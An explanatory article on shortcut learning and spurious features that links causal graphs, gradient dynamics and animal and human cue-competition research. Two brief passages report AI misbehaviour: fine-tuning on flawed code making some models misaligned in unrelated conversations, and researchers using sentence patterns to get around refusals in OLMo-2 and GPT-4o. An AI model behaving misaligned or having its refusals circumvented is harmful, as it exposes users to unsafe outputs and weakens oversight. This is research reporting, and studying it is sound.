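# How stated causal structure in training data affects shortcut learning and reliance on spurious features

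## When the training data do not say which feature matters

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model bases its answers on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data, instead of the feature its developers meant it to use. The usual example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and then fails on a cow on a beach. Psychologists study a related problem in animals and people, who also learn to rely on some clues and neglect others. One possible remedy is to tell the learner which clues produce the outcome and which merely accompany it. For a neural network, the effect of such a statement depends on the stage of training at which it appears.

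A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it on examples, each of which pairs an input (such as a photograph or a review) with a label, the answer they want the network to give. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels. A feature is any property of the input that could help predict the label, such as an animal's outline or the colour of the background. Psychologists use the word "cue" in much the same way, for information that an animal or a person uses to predict an outcome.

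A core feature is one whose relation to the label is meant to hold wherever the model is used. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A shortcut is a rule based on a spurious feature, so it works in training but fails when the correlation changes. Such a change is one kind of distribution shift, which is any difference between the mix of examples in training and the mix the model is later used on.

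Ordinary testing misses shortcuts because developers usually test on examples held out at random from the same collection, which contain the same correlations. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave a toy example in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when position no longer predicted the shape. It had learned to classify the pictures by position instead of shape. The training pictures could not have corrected this, because position and shape matched the same label in every one.

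### A hundred hotel reviews

Suppose a developer collects 100 hotel reviews and wants a model that separates favourable ones from unfavourable ones. Fifty are labelled 1, and all of these are favourable and mention breakfast. The other fifty are labelled 0, and all of these are unfavourable and don't mention breakfast. A rule based only on tone would label all 100 reviews correctly, and so would a rule based only on whether a review mentions breakfast.

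The developer then tests both rules on reviews from another source, where guests mention breakfast only to complain about it. The tone rule still scores 100%, but the breakfast rule scores 0%.

Two features with two values each give four possible kinds of review, but the training set contains only favourable reviews with breakfast and unfavourable reviews without it. A rule can give either answer on each of the other two kinds without making a training error, so 2 × 2 = 4 different rules fit the data perfectly.

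| Answer 1 if the review… | Training reviews | All four kinds equally common | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| is favourable | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| mentions breakfast | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| is favourable and mentions breakfast | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| is favourable or mentions breakfast | 100% | 75% | 50% |

More reviews of the same two kinds would not help, because the other two kinds would still be missing. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the general point that training minimises error on examples from one domain, so by definition the training objective does not determine performance outside that domain. Real inputs have far more than two features, so more rules fit the training data perfectly.

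The usual name for this condition, underspecification, comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They tested production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, and found that models with equal scores on held-out data performed differently on tests of particular weaknesses. Changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in a training run, could produce a model with a different shortcut.

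D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a harder problem, in which the spurious feature is the better predictor in training. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may have reflected information that the image did not otherwise contain, in which case the most accurate model on that data had to use it. The same problem would arise in the hotel example if tone matched the label in 95 reviews and breakfast in all 100. Ignoring breakfast would then lower a model's training accuracy. It would not do so in the original example, so the tie is easier to influence from outside.

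Language models show the same split. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 79 transformers (the network design behind current language models) that learned to turn English statements into yes/no questions. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and another moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules turn "The boy can swim" into the same question, but only the main-clause rule turns "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a correct English question. The training data contained only sentences for which both rules give the same result. All 79 models reached perfect accuracy on sentences of this kind, but when the rules gave different results, the models fell into two clusters, one with low accuracy and one with high. In a companion experiment with classifiers, a third cluster followed a heuristic instead of either expected rule, much as the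 last two rows of the table would suggest.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) found that when two features are equally predictive, networks favour the one that is easier to extract from the input. This preference comes from the network and the form of the input, and it can lead the network to rely on the wrong feature.

### What an arrow adds to a correlation

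In European statistics, the number of storks is a reasonable predictor of the human birth rate. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to show that a correlation is not enough to predict the effect of an intervention. A model fitted to those figures would wrongly forecast more births if someone released more storks. It is accurate only while conditions stay as they were when the figures were collected.

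A causal graph supplies the missing information by drawing an arrow from one variable to another when the first directly causes the second. The arrows get their meaning from interventions, which set a variable from outside and override whatever normally determines it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes an intervention as breaking the arrows that point into the variable. The intervention can then affect other variables only through the arrows that lead out. If no path of arrows runs from storks to births, releasing storks does not affect births.

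Here is one causal story for the hotel reviews. The developer took half of them from a booking site whose form asks about breakfast, and half from a complaints forum that has no such question. An annotator then read each review and wrote 1 if it sounded pleased:

breakfast ← website → tone → label

On this graph, deleting the sentence about breakfast leaves the label as it was, while rewriting the praise as complaint flips it. But the same 100 rows fit another story, in which the annotator's job was to mark reviews that discuss the food:

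tone ← website → breakfast → label

Now breakfast is the core feature and tone the spurious one. Every review and every label is the same as before.

*Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) gives the general principle that a probability distribution does not determine how it would change if outside conditions changed. Every causal conclusion therefore depends on a causal assumption that passive observation cannot test. Collecting more data does not reduce this dependence, although it does reduce the influence of a statistician's prior guess about the size of an effect.

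Patterns of correlation do rule out some causal graphs, though often several remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that if X and Z are correlated but become independent once Y is known, then X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z all fit equally well. The entry also lists conditions under which the direction of the arrows can be recovered, such as knowing which variables come earlier in time. These conditions are further assumptions, and most such methods would fail on the hotel data anyway, because tone, breakfast and label always vary together.

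A causal graph also does not settle by itself which feature is core. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 65 machine-learning papers and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed to carry over to new data, differed from what a human would use, or did social harm. These tests can disagree with the causal one. For example, the tides and the brightness of the night sky are both effects of the moon's phase, and neither causes the other, yet one reliably predicts the other. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, make the choice depend on the task. When a model sorts photographs of waterbirds from landbirds,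 the background is spurious if the aim is to classify by the bird's own traits and relevant if the aim is to classify by habitat. The definition of a core feature above follows theirs in depending on what someone intends. A causal graph is one precise way to record that intention and to specify which changes the model should be robust to.

### How a statement can reach the weights

A developer who knows the right causal graph for the hotel reviews can tag each review to mark the mention of breakfast as an accident of how the data were collected, instruct the model to judge the tone and ignore the topic, or add an explanation to each answer, such as "favourable, because the guest praises the staff". The developer can also leave the graph unstated and build it into the training procedure, for instance by requiring that the answer stay the same when the breakfast sentence is missing.

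None of these acts by itself. Training works by repeating one step. Write xᵢ for the i-th input, yᵢ for its target (the output that training pushes the network towards), θ for the weights, and f(xᵢ; θ) for the network's answer. The objective L averages a penalty ℓ for wrong answers over the n examples, and each step moves the weights a small distance η in the direction that lowers it fastest:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

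θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L(θₖ)

∇L is the gradient, the list of slopes that shows how the objective would respond to a small change in each weight. Two developers could use the same network, step size and random seed, while one believes that the mentions of breakfast are an accident of how the data were collected and the other believes that they are what the task is about. If their inputs, targets, objective, examples and starting weights are identical, their first gradients are identical, and so are their weights after one step. The same holds for every later step, so they finish with the same model. A note in the dataset's documentation that explains where the breakfast mentions came from has no effect on the model if no part of the training run reads it.

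A statement therefore has to change at least one of those five things.

- The inputs change if the developer writes an instruction into the text of every training review, or cuts something out. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, studied the cutting. A model that could read its whole working could also express the correct rule, yet a bias towards simple solutions led it to a shortcut that used text outside the current subtask. Showing the model each subtask in isolation ruled that failure out.
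- Explanations usually enter through the targets. The network must then produce the reason as well as the 1 or 0, and training penalises errors in both.
- The objective can include a further penalty, such as one for answers that change when the breakfast sentence disappears. A tag that records which reviews mention breakfast often works through such a term, and does nothing until some part of the procedure uses it. Assumptions can also sit in the design of the network. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors at every position in an image, could not have taken the location shortcut with the stars and moons.
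- The set of examples can grow or shift in weight. Adding ten favourable reviews without breakfast and ten unfavourable ones with it leaves the tone rule at 120 out of 120 and drops the breakfast rule to 100 out of 120. Separate documents that describe how the reviews came about are also additional examples. Variety may matter even without counterexamples. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that models trained on a vocabulary of 100 tokens (the units of text a model reads), with each token's role fixed throughout training, failed when the test reversed the roles, while models with a larger vocabulary passed.
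- Starting weights differ if the network has already trained on something else, including text that states the causal relation.

A statement about which feature matters must affect the gradients to influence training, but this does not guarantee the intended effect. Suppose the sentence "judge the tone, ignore the topic" begins all 100 reviews and the network starts from random weights. The sentence changes the gradients, but it favours neither tone nor breakfast, because its words are arbitrary codes to this network and it appears equally often with labels 1 and 0.

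By contrast, a pretrained language model has already learned to predict text from a very large collection, and its weights link "tone" with praise and complaint before it sees the first hotel review. The same sentence can change how the model processes a review from the first training step. The label names also matter, because "favourable" and "unfavourable" suggest tone more than 1 and 0 do.

What a model learns in pretraining can also be unstable. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes taking checkpoints saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuning them all on the same dataset, which means training them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The dataset was computer code with security flaws, and training on such code can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Some checkpoints became measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer.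 The paper conjectures that the internal representations on which fine-tuning builds can break and recover during pretraining.

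## How features compete when nothing is stated

When two features predict the same answer and nothing in the training material ranks them, a learner usually still relies on one more than the other. Psychologists call this cue competition, in which an animal or a person learns less about a cue when another cue predicts the same outcome. The best-known example is blocking, which Leon Kamin demonstrated in rats in the late 1960s.

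Kamin first paired a noise with a mild electric shock until the rats feared the noise. He then presented the noise together with a light, again followed by the shock. When he tested the light alone, these rats showed little fear of it, but rats that had gone through only the second stage did fear it. Both groups had experienced the light followed by shock equally often, so the number of pairings could not explain the difference. Only the first group already expected the shock when the light was introduced.

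(Researchers who study practice schedules use "blocked" in an unrelated sense. Blocked practice groups all the trials of one kind together instead of mixing them with other kinds.)

### A rule for dividing up the outcome

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule that produces blocking. After each trial, the strength Vᵢ of every cue that was present changes by

ΔVᵢ = αᵢ (y − ΣVⱼ)

Here y is the size of the outcome, and ΣVⱼ adds up the strengths of all the cues present, which gives the prediction. The bracket is therefore the prediction error, and all the cues on a trial share it. The learning rate αᵢ is higher for a more noticeable cue. (The original rule has a second rate for the outcome, which αᵢ absorbs here.)

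Suppose two cues with learning rates of 0.4 and 0.1 are trained together to predict an outcome of 1. If both strengths start at zero, the first trial has an error of 1 and raises them to 0.4 and 0.1. The combined prediction is then 0.5, so the second trial adds half as much and raises them to 0.6 and 0.15. The error halves on every trial, and the strengths approach 0.8 and 0.2. If the second cue had been trained alone, its strength would have approached 1. Learning less about a cue because it was trained alongside a more noticeable one is called overshadowing.

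If the first cue has instead already reached 0.6 when the second appears, the two cues divide the remaining 0.4 in the same ratio of 4 to 1.

| First cue before joint training | First cue ends at | Second cue ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows Kamin's result. The first cue predicts the whole outcome, so the error is zero and the model learns nothing about the second cue.

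The same arithmetic applies to the hotel reviews. The first cue is a mention of breakfast, which is easy to detect, and the second is a favourable tone. Reviews labelled 0 contain neither cue, so the model predicts 0 for them from the start and they do not affect what it learns. After training from zero weights, the model gives a complaint about breakfast a score of 0.8 and a favourable review without breakfast a score of 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, it gets both wrong, although it labels all 100 training reviews correctly.

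The Rescorla–Wagner rule is also gradient descent in a very small neural network. Let xⱼ be 1 when cue j is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the network's output be the weighted sum f(x) = ΣVⱼxⱼ. For a penalty of half the squared error, the slope with respect to one weight is

∂/∂Vᵢ ½(y − f(x))² = −(y − f(x)) xᵢ

A step of size αᵢ against this slope changes Vᵢ by αᵢ(y − f(x))xᵢ. This equals the Rescorla–Wagner change when the cue is present and zero when it is absent. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* (Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues, 2022) describes the Rescorla–Wagner rule as essentially a version of the "delta rule" that the engineers Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. Later researchers extended the delta rule to networks with intermediate layers, which led to backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in deep networks.

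Most networks use one learning rate for all their weights, but inputs of different sizes have the same effect as different learning rates. If one input is twice as large as another, its contribution to the output grows four times as fast, because its size scales both the gradient of its weight and the effect of that weight on the output. A cue twice as large as its competitor therefore has the same effect as learning rates of 0.4 and 0.1.

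In this linear model, the noticeable cue gains its advantage only because the data fit more than one solution. When the cues always appear together, any two strengths that add up to 1 fit the trials. If the data also include trials on which the second cue appears alone and the outcome still follows, the only strengths that fit every trial are 0 for the noticeable cue and 1 for the second. The learning rule would eventually reach these strengths, whatever the learning rates. Deep networks, however, can keep preferring the noticeable cue even when the data favor the other one.

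### Gradient starvation

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss instead of squared error. For an example with label y, either +1 or −1, the loss is log(1 + e^(−yf)), where f is the network's output. The margin yf is positive when the network is right and increases as it becomes more confident in the right answer. The example's gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + e^(yf)), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.05 at a margin of 3 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once a network classifies an example confidently from one feature, that example therefore contributes almost nothing to learning other features.

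*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation". It analysed a case in which one feature appears in every example of a class and another appears in only some. Learning the frequent feature shrinks the gradient for the rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) developed the theory and illustrated it with two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a small network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. Moving the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, made the network rely on the horizontal coordinate alone. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

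The formal definition compares fully trained networks. Let s₁ be the strength of the first feature in the data and z₂* the trained network's response to the second. The first feature starves the second if

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

so that strengthening the first feature weakens the final response to the second. The paper proves that this happens when the first feature is the stronger and the two overlap across examples. The proof covers a simplified network whose output is linear in its weights.

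The same analysis suggested a remedy called spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. This keeps the network from becoming so confident that its examples stop contributing to training. In the plane example, it restored the curved boundary. But the penalty doesn't distinguish core features from spurious ones, so it would encourage the network to learn a weak spurious feature as readily as a weak core one. *Gradient Starvation* also points out that starving the other features prevents some overfitting if the dominant feature still works on new data.

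### Predictive features and available ones

Hermann and colleagues objected that "strength" in this theory mixes predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label, with availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. Their 2023 experiments varied the two separately.

They generated a core value and a shortcut value for each example and embedded both in a list of 100 numbers. The core feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its part of the input by a constant. In other experiments, they made the core feature less available by passing it through additional nonlinear layers. They then measured how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier for the same data would. They needed this comparison because relying partly on the shortcut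 can be correct when it carries real information.

Once the more available feature was amplified enough, networks preferred it even when it was less predictive than the other. This bias was larger in deeper networks. In one image test, the core feature was the colour of a square and the shortcut was the colour of a circle. A standard image network was biased towards the circle's colour when the circle took up more of the picture, even if that colour predicted the label less well. The researchers suggest this may help explain why image classifiers so often rely on backgrounds, which fill more of a photograph than the object does.

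Linear models were relatively unbiased in these experiments, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias. In the worked example, a linear model gave the noticeable cue four times the weight, but those cues always occurred together. The two features here sometimes disagreed, so a linear model could learn from the data how to weigh them. The nonlinear networks were trained on the same data and still favoured the available feature. Rescorla and Wagner's rule explains why the more noticeable cue gets more weight when cues always occur together, but it doesn't explain this further bias.

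### How rare the exceptions can be

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, mathematically analyzed how a nonlinear network trains. Each input in their model is a list of d entries, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, a function called exclusive-or (XOR), so neither entry alone predicts it. The third entry is the spurious feature, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining entries are noise.

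The network has one hidden layer and trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of examples. The theorem applies when exceptions are very rare, with λ much smaller than 1/log d. As d grows, accuracy then approaches 100% on examples where the spurious feature matches the label and 0% on examples where it does not. This happens even with roughly as many examples as would be enough to learn XOR if the third entry were uninformative.

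Within very few steps, training aligns the signs of the weights so that the hidden units pass the spurious feature on in the right direction. The weights for both features can then grow by a similar proportion at each step, but those for the spurious feature receive an extra push that is larger by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithmic terms, or about 100 with 10,000 entries. The network soon bases its answers entirely on the third entry. It then has large margins on nearly all the examples, and its learning of XOR slows exponentially, much as gradient starvation would predict.

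The theorem covers a fixed length of training and a share of exceptions that shrinks to zero. LaBonte and Muthukumar also ran simulations with more exceptions, in which the network eventually learned XOR. Some hidden units came to carry the core feature, while others kept the spurious one.

A simplified calculation for a single unit shows why exceptions matter so much. Confidence in the shortcut stops rising at a margin of log((1 − λ)/λ), where it matches the shortcut's actual reliability. From there the core feature grows at a rate of

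2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

The rate is about 0.40 when one example in ten breaks the correlation and about 0.09 when one in a hundred does. In the hotel data, no review breaks it, and the rate is zero.

Batch size also affects the competition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with their class. The networks learned the colour before the digit, and smaller batches reduced the bias towards colour. Their theory predicts that full-batch training favours the shortcut and mini-batch training favours the core feature, which seems to conflict with LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR theorem about mini-batches. But Li and colleagues assume that the network already contains a separate subnetwork for each feature, whereas the XOR theorem assumes random initial weights and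 batches large enough that sampling noise has little influence. It is unclear which assumptions better describe large networks in practice.

Inputs that predict nothing can also interfere with learning. In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) trained small networks to learn a difficult rule from data with many irrelevant inputs and no shortcut. Accuracy on the hardest cases stayed near 50%, but rose to about 70% when they froze the first-layer weights attached to the irrelevant inputs. The network still received those inputs but could no longer adapt to them.

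### Whether early training protects against a later shortcut

Blocking suggests a possible defence. If a network first learned the core feature from data in which the spurious feature was uninformative, it would have little error left when the correlation appeared. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by varying how often an image's texture matched its label early in training, then measuring accuracy on images whose texture pointed to the wrong class.

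The defence worked well on simple artificial shapes. A small network got 5.6% of the conflicting images right when trained normally and 81.2% right when its training began with random textures.

The results were much weaker with photographs. The researchers laid a texture over each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. In one version of the experiment, they mostly used encoders, which are networks that other developers had already trained to turn images into useful features, and fitted only a simple classifier on top of the frozen features. In another version, they trained whole networks from scratch, then trained them for up to 48 more epochs (passes through the training set) on images with a strong texture shortcut.

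| How often texture matched the label | Classifier on frozen features | Whole network | After 1 epoch with the shortcut | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 56.9% | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 25% | 55.2% | 24.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Accuracy on images whose texture points to the wrong class.*

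Networks previously trained on data with uninformative textures began with a clear advantage, but they lost most of it after one epoch of training on data that contained the shortcut. After 48 epochs, every network based its answers on texture. Park and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep breaking the correlation throughout later training, because the effect of breaking it only at the start does not last.

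The Rescorla–Wagner numbers may help explain why the defence failed. Blocking is complete only when the earlier cue already predicts the whole outcome. These networks recognised fewer than a third of the conflicting objects before the shortcut was introduced, so they still had a large error that texture could remove. This is only a partial explanation, because remaining error does not by itself force a network to give up what it has learned.

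The frozen-feature column supports the earlier distinction between a tie and a bias. Accuracy declined slowly while some images still broke the correlation and collapsed only when none did, as expected of a linear classifier. When the whole network was trained, accuracy fell steadily from the first increase in the correlation. The two versions also differ in how much the networks had already learned, so nonlinearity may not be the only cause of the difference.

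Degrading the images did not help, although part of the study's motivation was the idea that poor early vision might discourage reliance on superficial detail. When the texture in degraded images still predicted the label perfectly, classifiers on frozen features scored only 5.6% on conflicting images, worse than with clear ones.

### Competition in language models

Cues can compete in a language model both while training changes its weights and while the trained model reads a prompt. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) studies the second case. Transformers use attention to combine information from different parts of a text. In linear attention, the model keeps a table of associations and updates it as it reads. The simplest version adds each new association to what is already in the table. Another version, DeltaNet, adds only the difference between the new association and what the table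 already predicts, which makes its update identical to the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

Qiao measured blocking as the fraction by which earlier training on one cue reduces the response to a second. In the worked example, pretraining the first cue to 0.6 lowers the response to the second from 0.2 to 0.08, so blocking is 0.6. Blocking is exactly 1 − (1 − α)^p for a delta rule with learning rate α and p earlier trials, and zero for the rule that only adds.

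Trained models showed the same contrast in a much weaker form. Qiao trained small transformers on general association tasks, then gave them a blocking test that was not part of their training. In single-layer models, the blocking measure was 0.084 with the delta rule and 0.002 with the additive rule, whereas the delta rule alone had given 0.942 in a simulation without training. Softmax attention, which most large language models use and which matches none of the classical learning rules, showed almost no blocking on a second test, with an effect of 0.014 against 0.103 for the delta rule. These results come from models with one or two layers and cover only what a model learns from its prompt. Softmax transformers may still show cue competition during training, because gradient descent sets their weights.

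In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place is in, always appeared in its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The pattern was therefore a spurious feature that identified the subject area. They then asked the models about the same facts in altered sentences.

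| Model size (parameters) | Usual pattern | Usual pattern, opposite meaning | Reworded, same meaning | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 90% | 53% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 75% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 84% | 40% |

*How often the model gave the associated answer, such as "France" for Paris.*

Substituting words of opposite meaning hardly changed the answers as long as the pattern stayed the same. But the models did far worse with a pattern from another subject, which should not happen if they relied only on memorised pairs of names such as "Paris" and "France". Unfamiliar wording explains some of the drop, especially in the smallest model, which also did poorly on ordinary rewordings. It explains much less of the drop in the largest model, which handled rewordings well but still lost 54 percentage points when the pattern came from another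 subject.

Evidence from models without this special training is less consistent. When Shaib and colleagues used synonyms in a sentence pattern from another domain, OLMo-2 7B's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of tweets fell from 85% to 48%. Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell only from 84% to 81%. The researchers also used sentence patterns to get around refusals in OLMo-2 and a version of GPT-4o, so the effect can affect safety.

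A spurious feature in the training answers is not always harmful. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good answers, with DPO and KTO, which learn from answers marked as better or worse. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models of three sizes on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples contained a spurious pattern.

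In one set of arithmetic problems, the correct solutions in the spurious examples contained particular words such as "number". Raising the share of these examples from 10% to 90% left accuracy almost unchanged with supervised fine-tuning (55.1% to 56.7%), DPO (77.5% to 78.1%) and KTO. In a set of questions about documents, the preferred response in the spurious examples was always "no answer". Raising their share by the same amount lowered accuracy from 46.5% to 10.8% with supervised fine-tuning, from 30.7% to 20.0% with KTO and from 30.9% to 28.4% with DPO.

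The two manipulations differ in what they leave for the model to learn. A solution can contain the word "number" and still be correct, so training on it continues to reward correct arithmetic. An example whose target is "no answer" gives no practice in answering. The second result therefore comes more from removing the core task from most of the data than from one cue displacing another. Shuieh and colleagues found that DPO and KTO did better in arithmetic, while supervised fine-tuning did better on most of the document questions.

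### Where the parallel with animal learning breaks down

The Rescorla–Wagner rule fits a linear network exactly, but it fits animals much less well. Under the rule, a cue's learned strength can change only when the cue is present. Yet in some experiments, more training on one cue alone weakens the response to another cue that had earlier appeared with it, an effect called backward blocking. Also, after an animal stops responding to a cue because it was repeatedly presented without its outcome, the response often returns after a delay. Qiao looked for such a recovery in 60 small trained transformers and found essentially none.

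Blocking in animals is less dependable than textbook accounts suggest. Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016), in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, reported 15 experiments that used established procedures and failed to reproduce blocking. Soto (2018) replied that the kinds of stimuli they used could explain the failures, and that current theories of associative learning predict such failures with those stimuli.

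Psychologists also disagree about whether animals fail to learn about a blocked cue or learn about it without showing it. In one study, animals began to respond to the blocked cue after the experimenters extinguished the response to its competitor, which suggests that they had learned about both. A later, similar study did not find this effect.

Some methods for repairing a biased classifier retrain only its last layer, on the assumption that the earlier layers have learned the core feature but the last layer gives it too little weight. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with frequent exceptions, the network had learned both features, so retraining the last layer could plausibly help. Under the conditions of their theorem, the network has barely learned the core feature, so retraining the last layer could do little to help.

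The rule also doesn't represent why a cue accompanies an outcome. Cues compete because they jointly predict one outcome and so share one error. If a model instead predicted each cue from the outcome, each prediction would have its own error, and learning about one cue wouldn't change the error for the other. In the rule, the direction of prediction depends on the order in which events occur, whereas people can also infer it from a cover story that describes some events as causes and others as effects.

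## How a stated causal direction changes what people learn from the same cues

An experimenter can reverse the causal direction of a learning task by changing only its cover story. *Predictive and Diagnostic Learning Within Causal Models* (Waldmann and Holyoak, 1992) used such stories to test whether blocking depends on the order in which people see events or on what they believe causes what. Participants read descriptions of fictitious people, answered yes or no about each, and then found out whether they were right. For half the participants, "yes" meant the person had a new disease, which affected people's appearance. For the other half, it meant the person's appearance triggered a new emotional response in observers.

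In the emotional-response story, the features are possible causes and participants predict their effect, which psychologists call predictive learning. In the disease story, the features are symptoms and participants infer their cause, which is called diagnostic learning. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts the same learning in both, because the cues and correct answers are the same.

### Identical trials, different ratings

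The first experiment had 24 students, 12 for each story. During 48 trials, they learned that pale skin always meant "yes" and normal skin always meant "no". Posture varied but did not predict the answer, and perspiration was always normal. For another 96 trials, the descriptions also included weight. Every pale person was underweight and nobody else was, so weight predicted the answer perfectly but was redundant, like the light in Kamin's experiment.

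The students rated each feature from −10 to +10, with 0 meaning "do not know". One group rated whether the feature was an effect of the disease, and the other whether it was a cause of the emotional response. Students who saw the features as causes rated weight far below skin, as blocking predicts. For students who saw them as symptoms, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. The story significantly affected the size of this difference (p < 0.01).

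Blocking was also incomplete. Students in the cause group rated weight above posture and perspiration, although the Rescorla–Wagner rule gives all three a strength of about zero. Most of them said they could not decide about weight because they had never seen an underweight person with normal skin.

The story also changed how students rated perspiration, which got a lower rating as a symptom than as a possible cause. Students had seen many people with the disease who perspired normally, so abnormal perspiration was clearly not a symptom. But they had never seen anyone with abnormal perspiration, so they could not know whether it would cause the emotional response.

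### Why causes compete and effects do not

Waldmann and Holyoak explained these results with what they called causal-model theory. On this theory, people learn links from causes to effects, even when they see the effects first, and can then reason along the links in either direction. They judge the strength of a link by how much more often the effect occurs when the cause is present:

ΔP = P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause)

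When an effect has several possible causes, this comparison can mislead. Coffee drinkers may have more heart disease only because more of them smoke. A fair test compares smokers who drink coffee with smokers who don't, and does the same for non-smokers.

The students in the cause group could not make such a comparison for weight. Nobody in the trials was underweight without also being pale. Among pale people, the emotional response already occurred every time, so being underweight could not make it more frequent. The students therefore could not tell from the trials whether weight was a cause.

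The students in the symptom group had no such gap. In the later trials, everyone with the disease was underweight and nobody else was, so ΔP was 1 − 0 = 1, the same as for pale skin. A disease can cause both pale skin and weight loss, so evidence for one link does not count against the other.

Probability theory gives a general version of this asymmetry. Suppose an effect has two independent causes, each present with probability 0.1, and occurs whenever at least one of them is present. Both are absent with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the effect has probability 0.19. The probability that the first cause was present, given the effect, is

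P(first cause | effect) = 0.1 / 0.19 ≈ 0.53

The second cause also has probability 0.53. If someone then learns that the second cause was present, that cause fully explains the effect, and the probability of the first cause returns to 0.1. This drop is called explaining away. In Waldmann and Holyoak's example, wet grass suggests rain, but less strongly after evidence that a sprinkler was on.

Blocking can follow the same arithmetic if participants are uncertain which features are causes. Suppose a participant gives each feature a 0.1 chance of being a cause, then sees two new features together, followed by the response. If nothing else could have produced the response, each feature's chance of being a cause rises to 0.53. But if earlier trials had already shown that one of them was a cause, the other's chance would stay at 0.1. The participant would have learned nothing about the redundant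 feature, which is different from learning that it has no effect.

Two symptoms of one disease behave differently. Suppose a disease affects one person in ten, and each symptom occurs in 80% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. Within each of these groups, the symptoms occur independently. The first symptom raises the probability of the disease from 0.1 to

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09) ≈ 0.47

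and the second raises it further, to

0.064 / (0.064 + 0.009) ≈ 0.88

Both symptoms support the same diagnosis. If the patient has the disease, the second symptom has a probability of 0.8 whether or not the first is present.

### When symptoms do seem to compete

In their second experiment, Waldmann and Holyoak gave 20 students the same stories and trials but asked both groups how well each feature predicted the correct answer. This time both groups rated weight as less predictive than skin, and the story made no significant difference. The result looks like ordinary blocking of one symptom by another.

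Waldmann and Holyoak attributed the symptom group's ratings to other possible causes of the same symptom. If the disease and one other condition each affect a tenth of the population, and both always cause weight loss, an underweight person has only a 0.53 chance of having the disease. The symptom is therefore uncertain evidence of the disease, even though the disease always produces it. But pale skin also has many other causes, which is a problem for this explanation. Waldmann and Holyoak suggested that people thought of other causes more readily for the weight symptom because it appeared later and always alongside pale skin, but they had not tested this.

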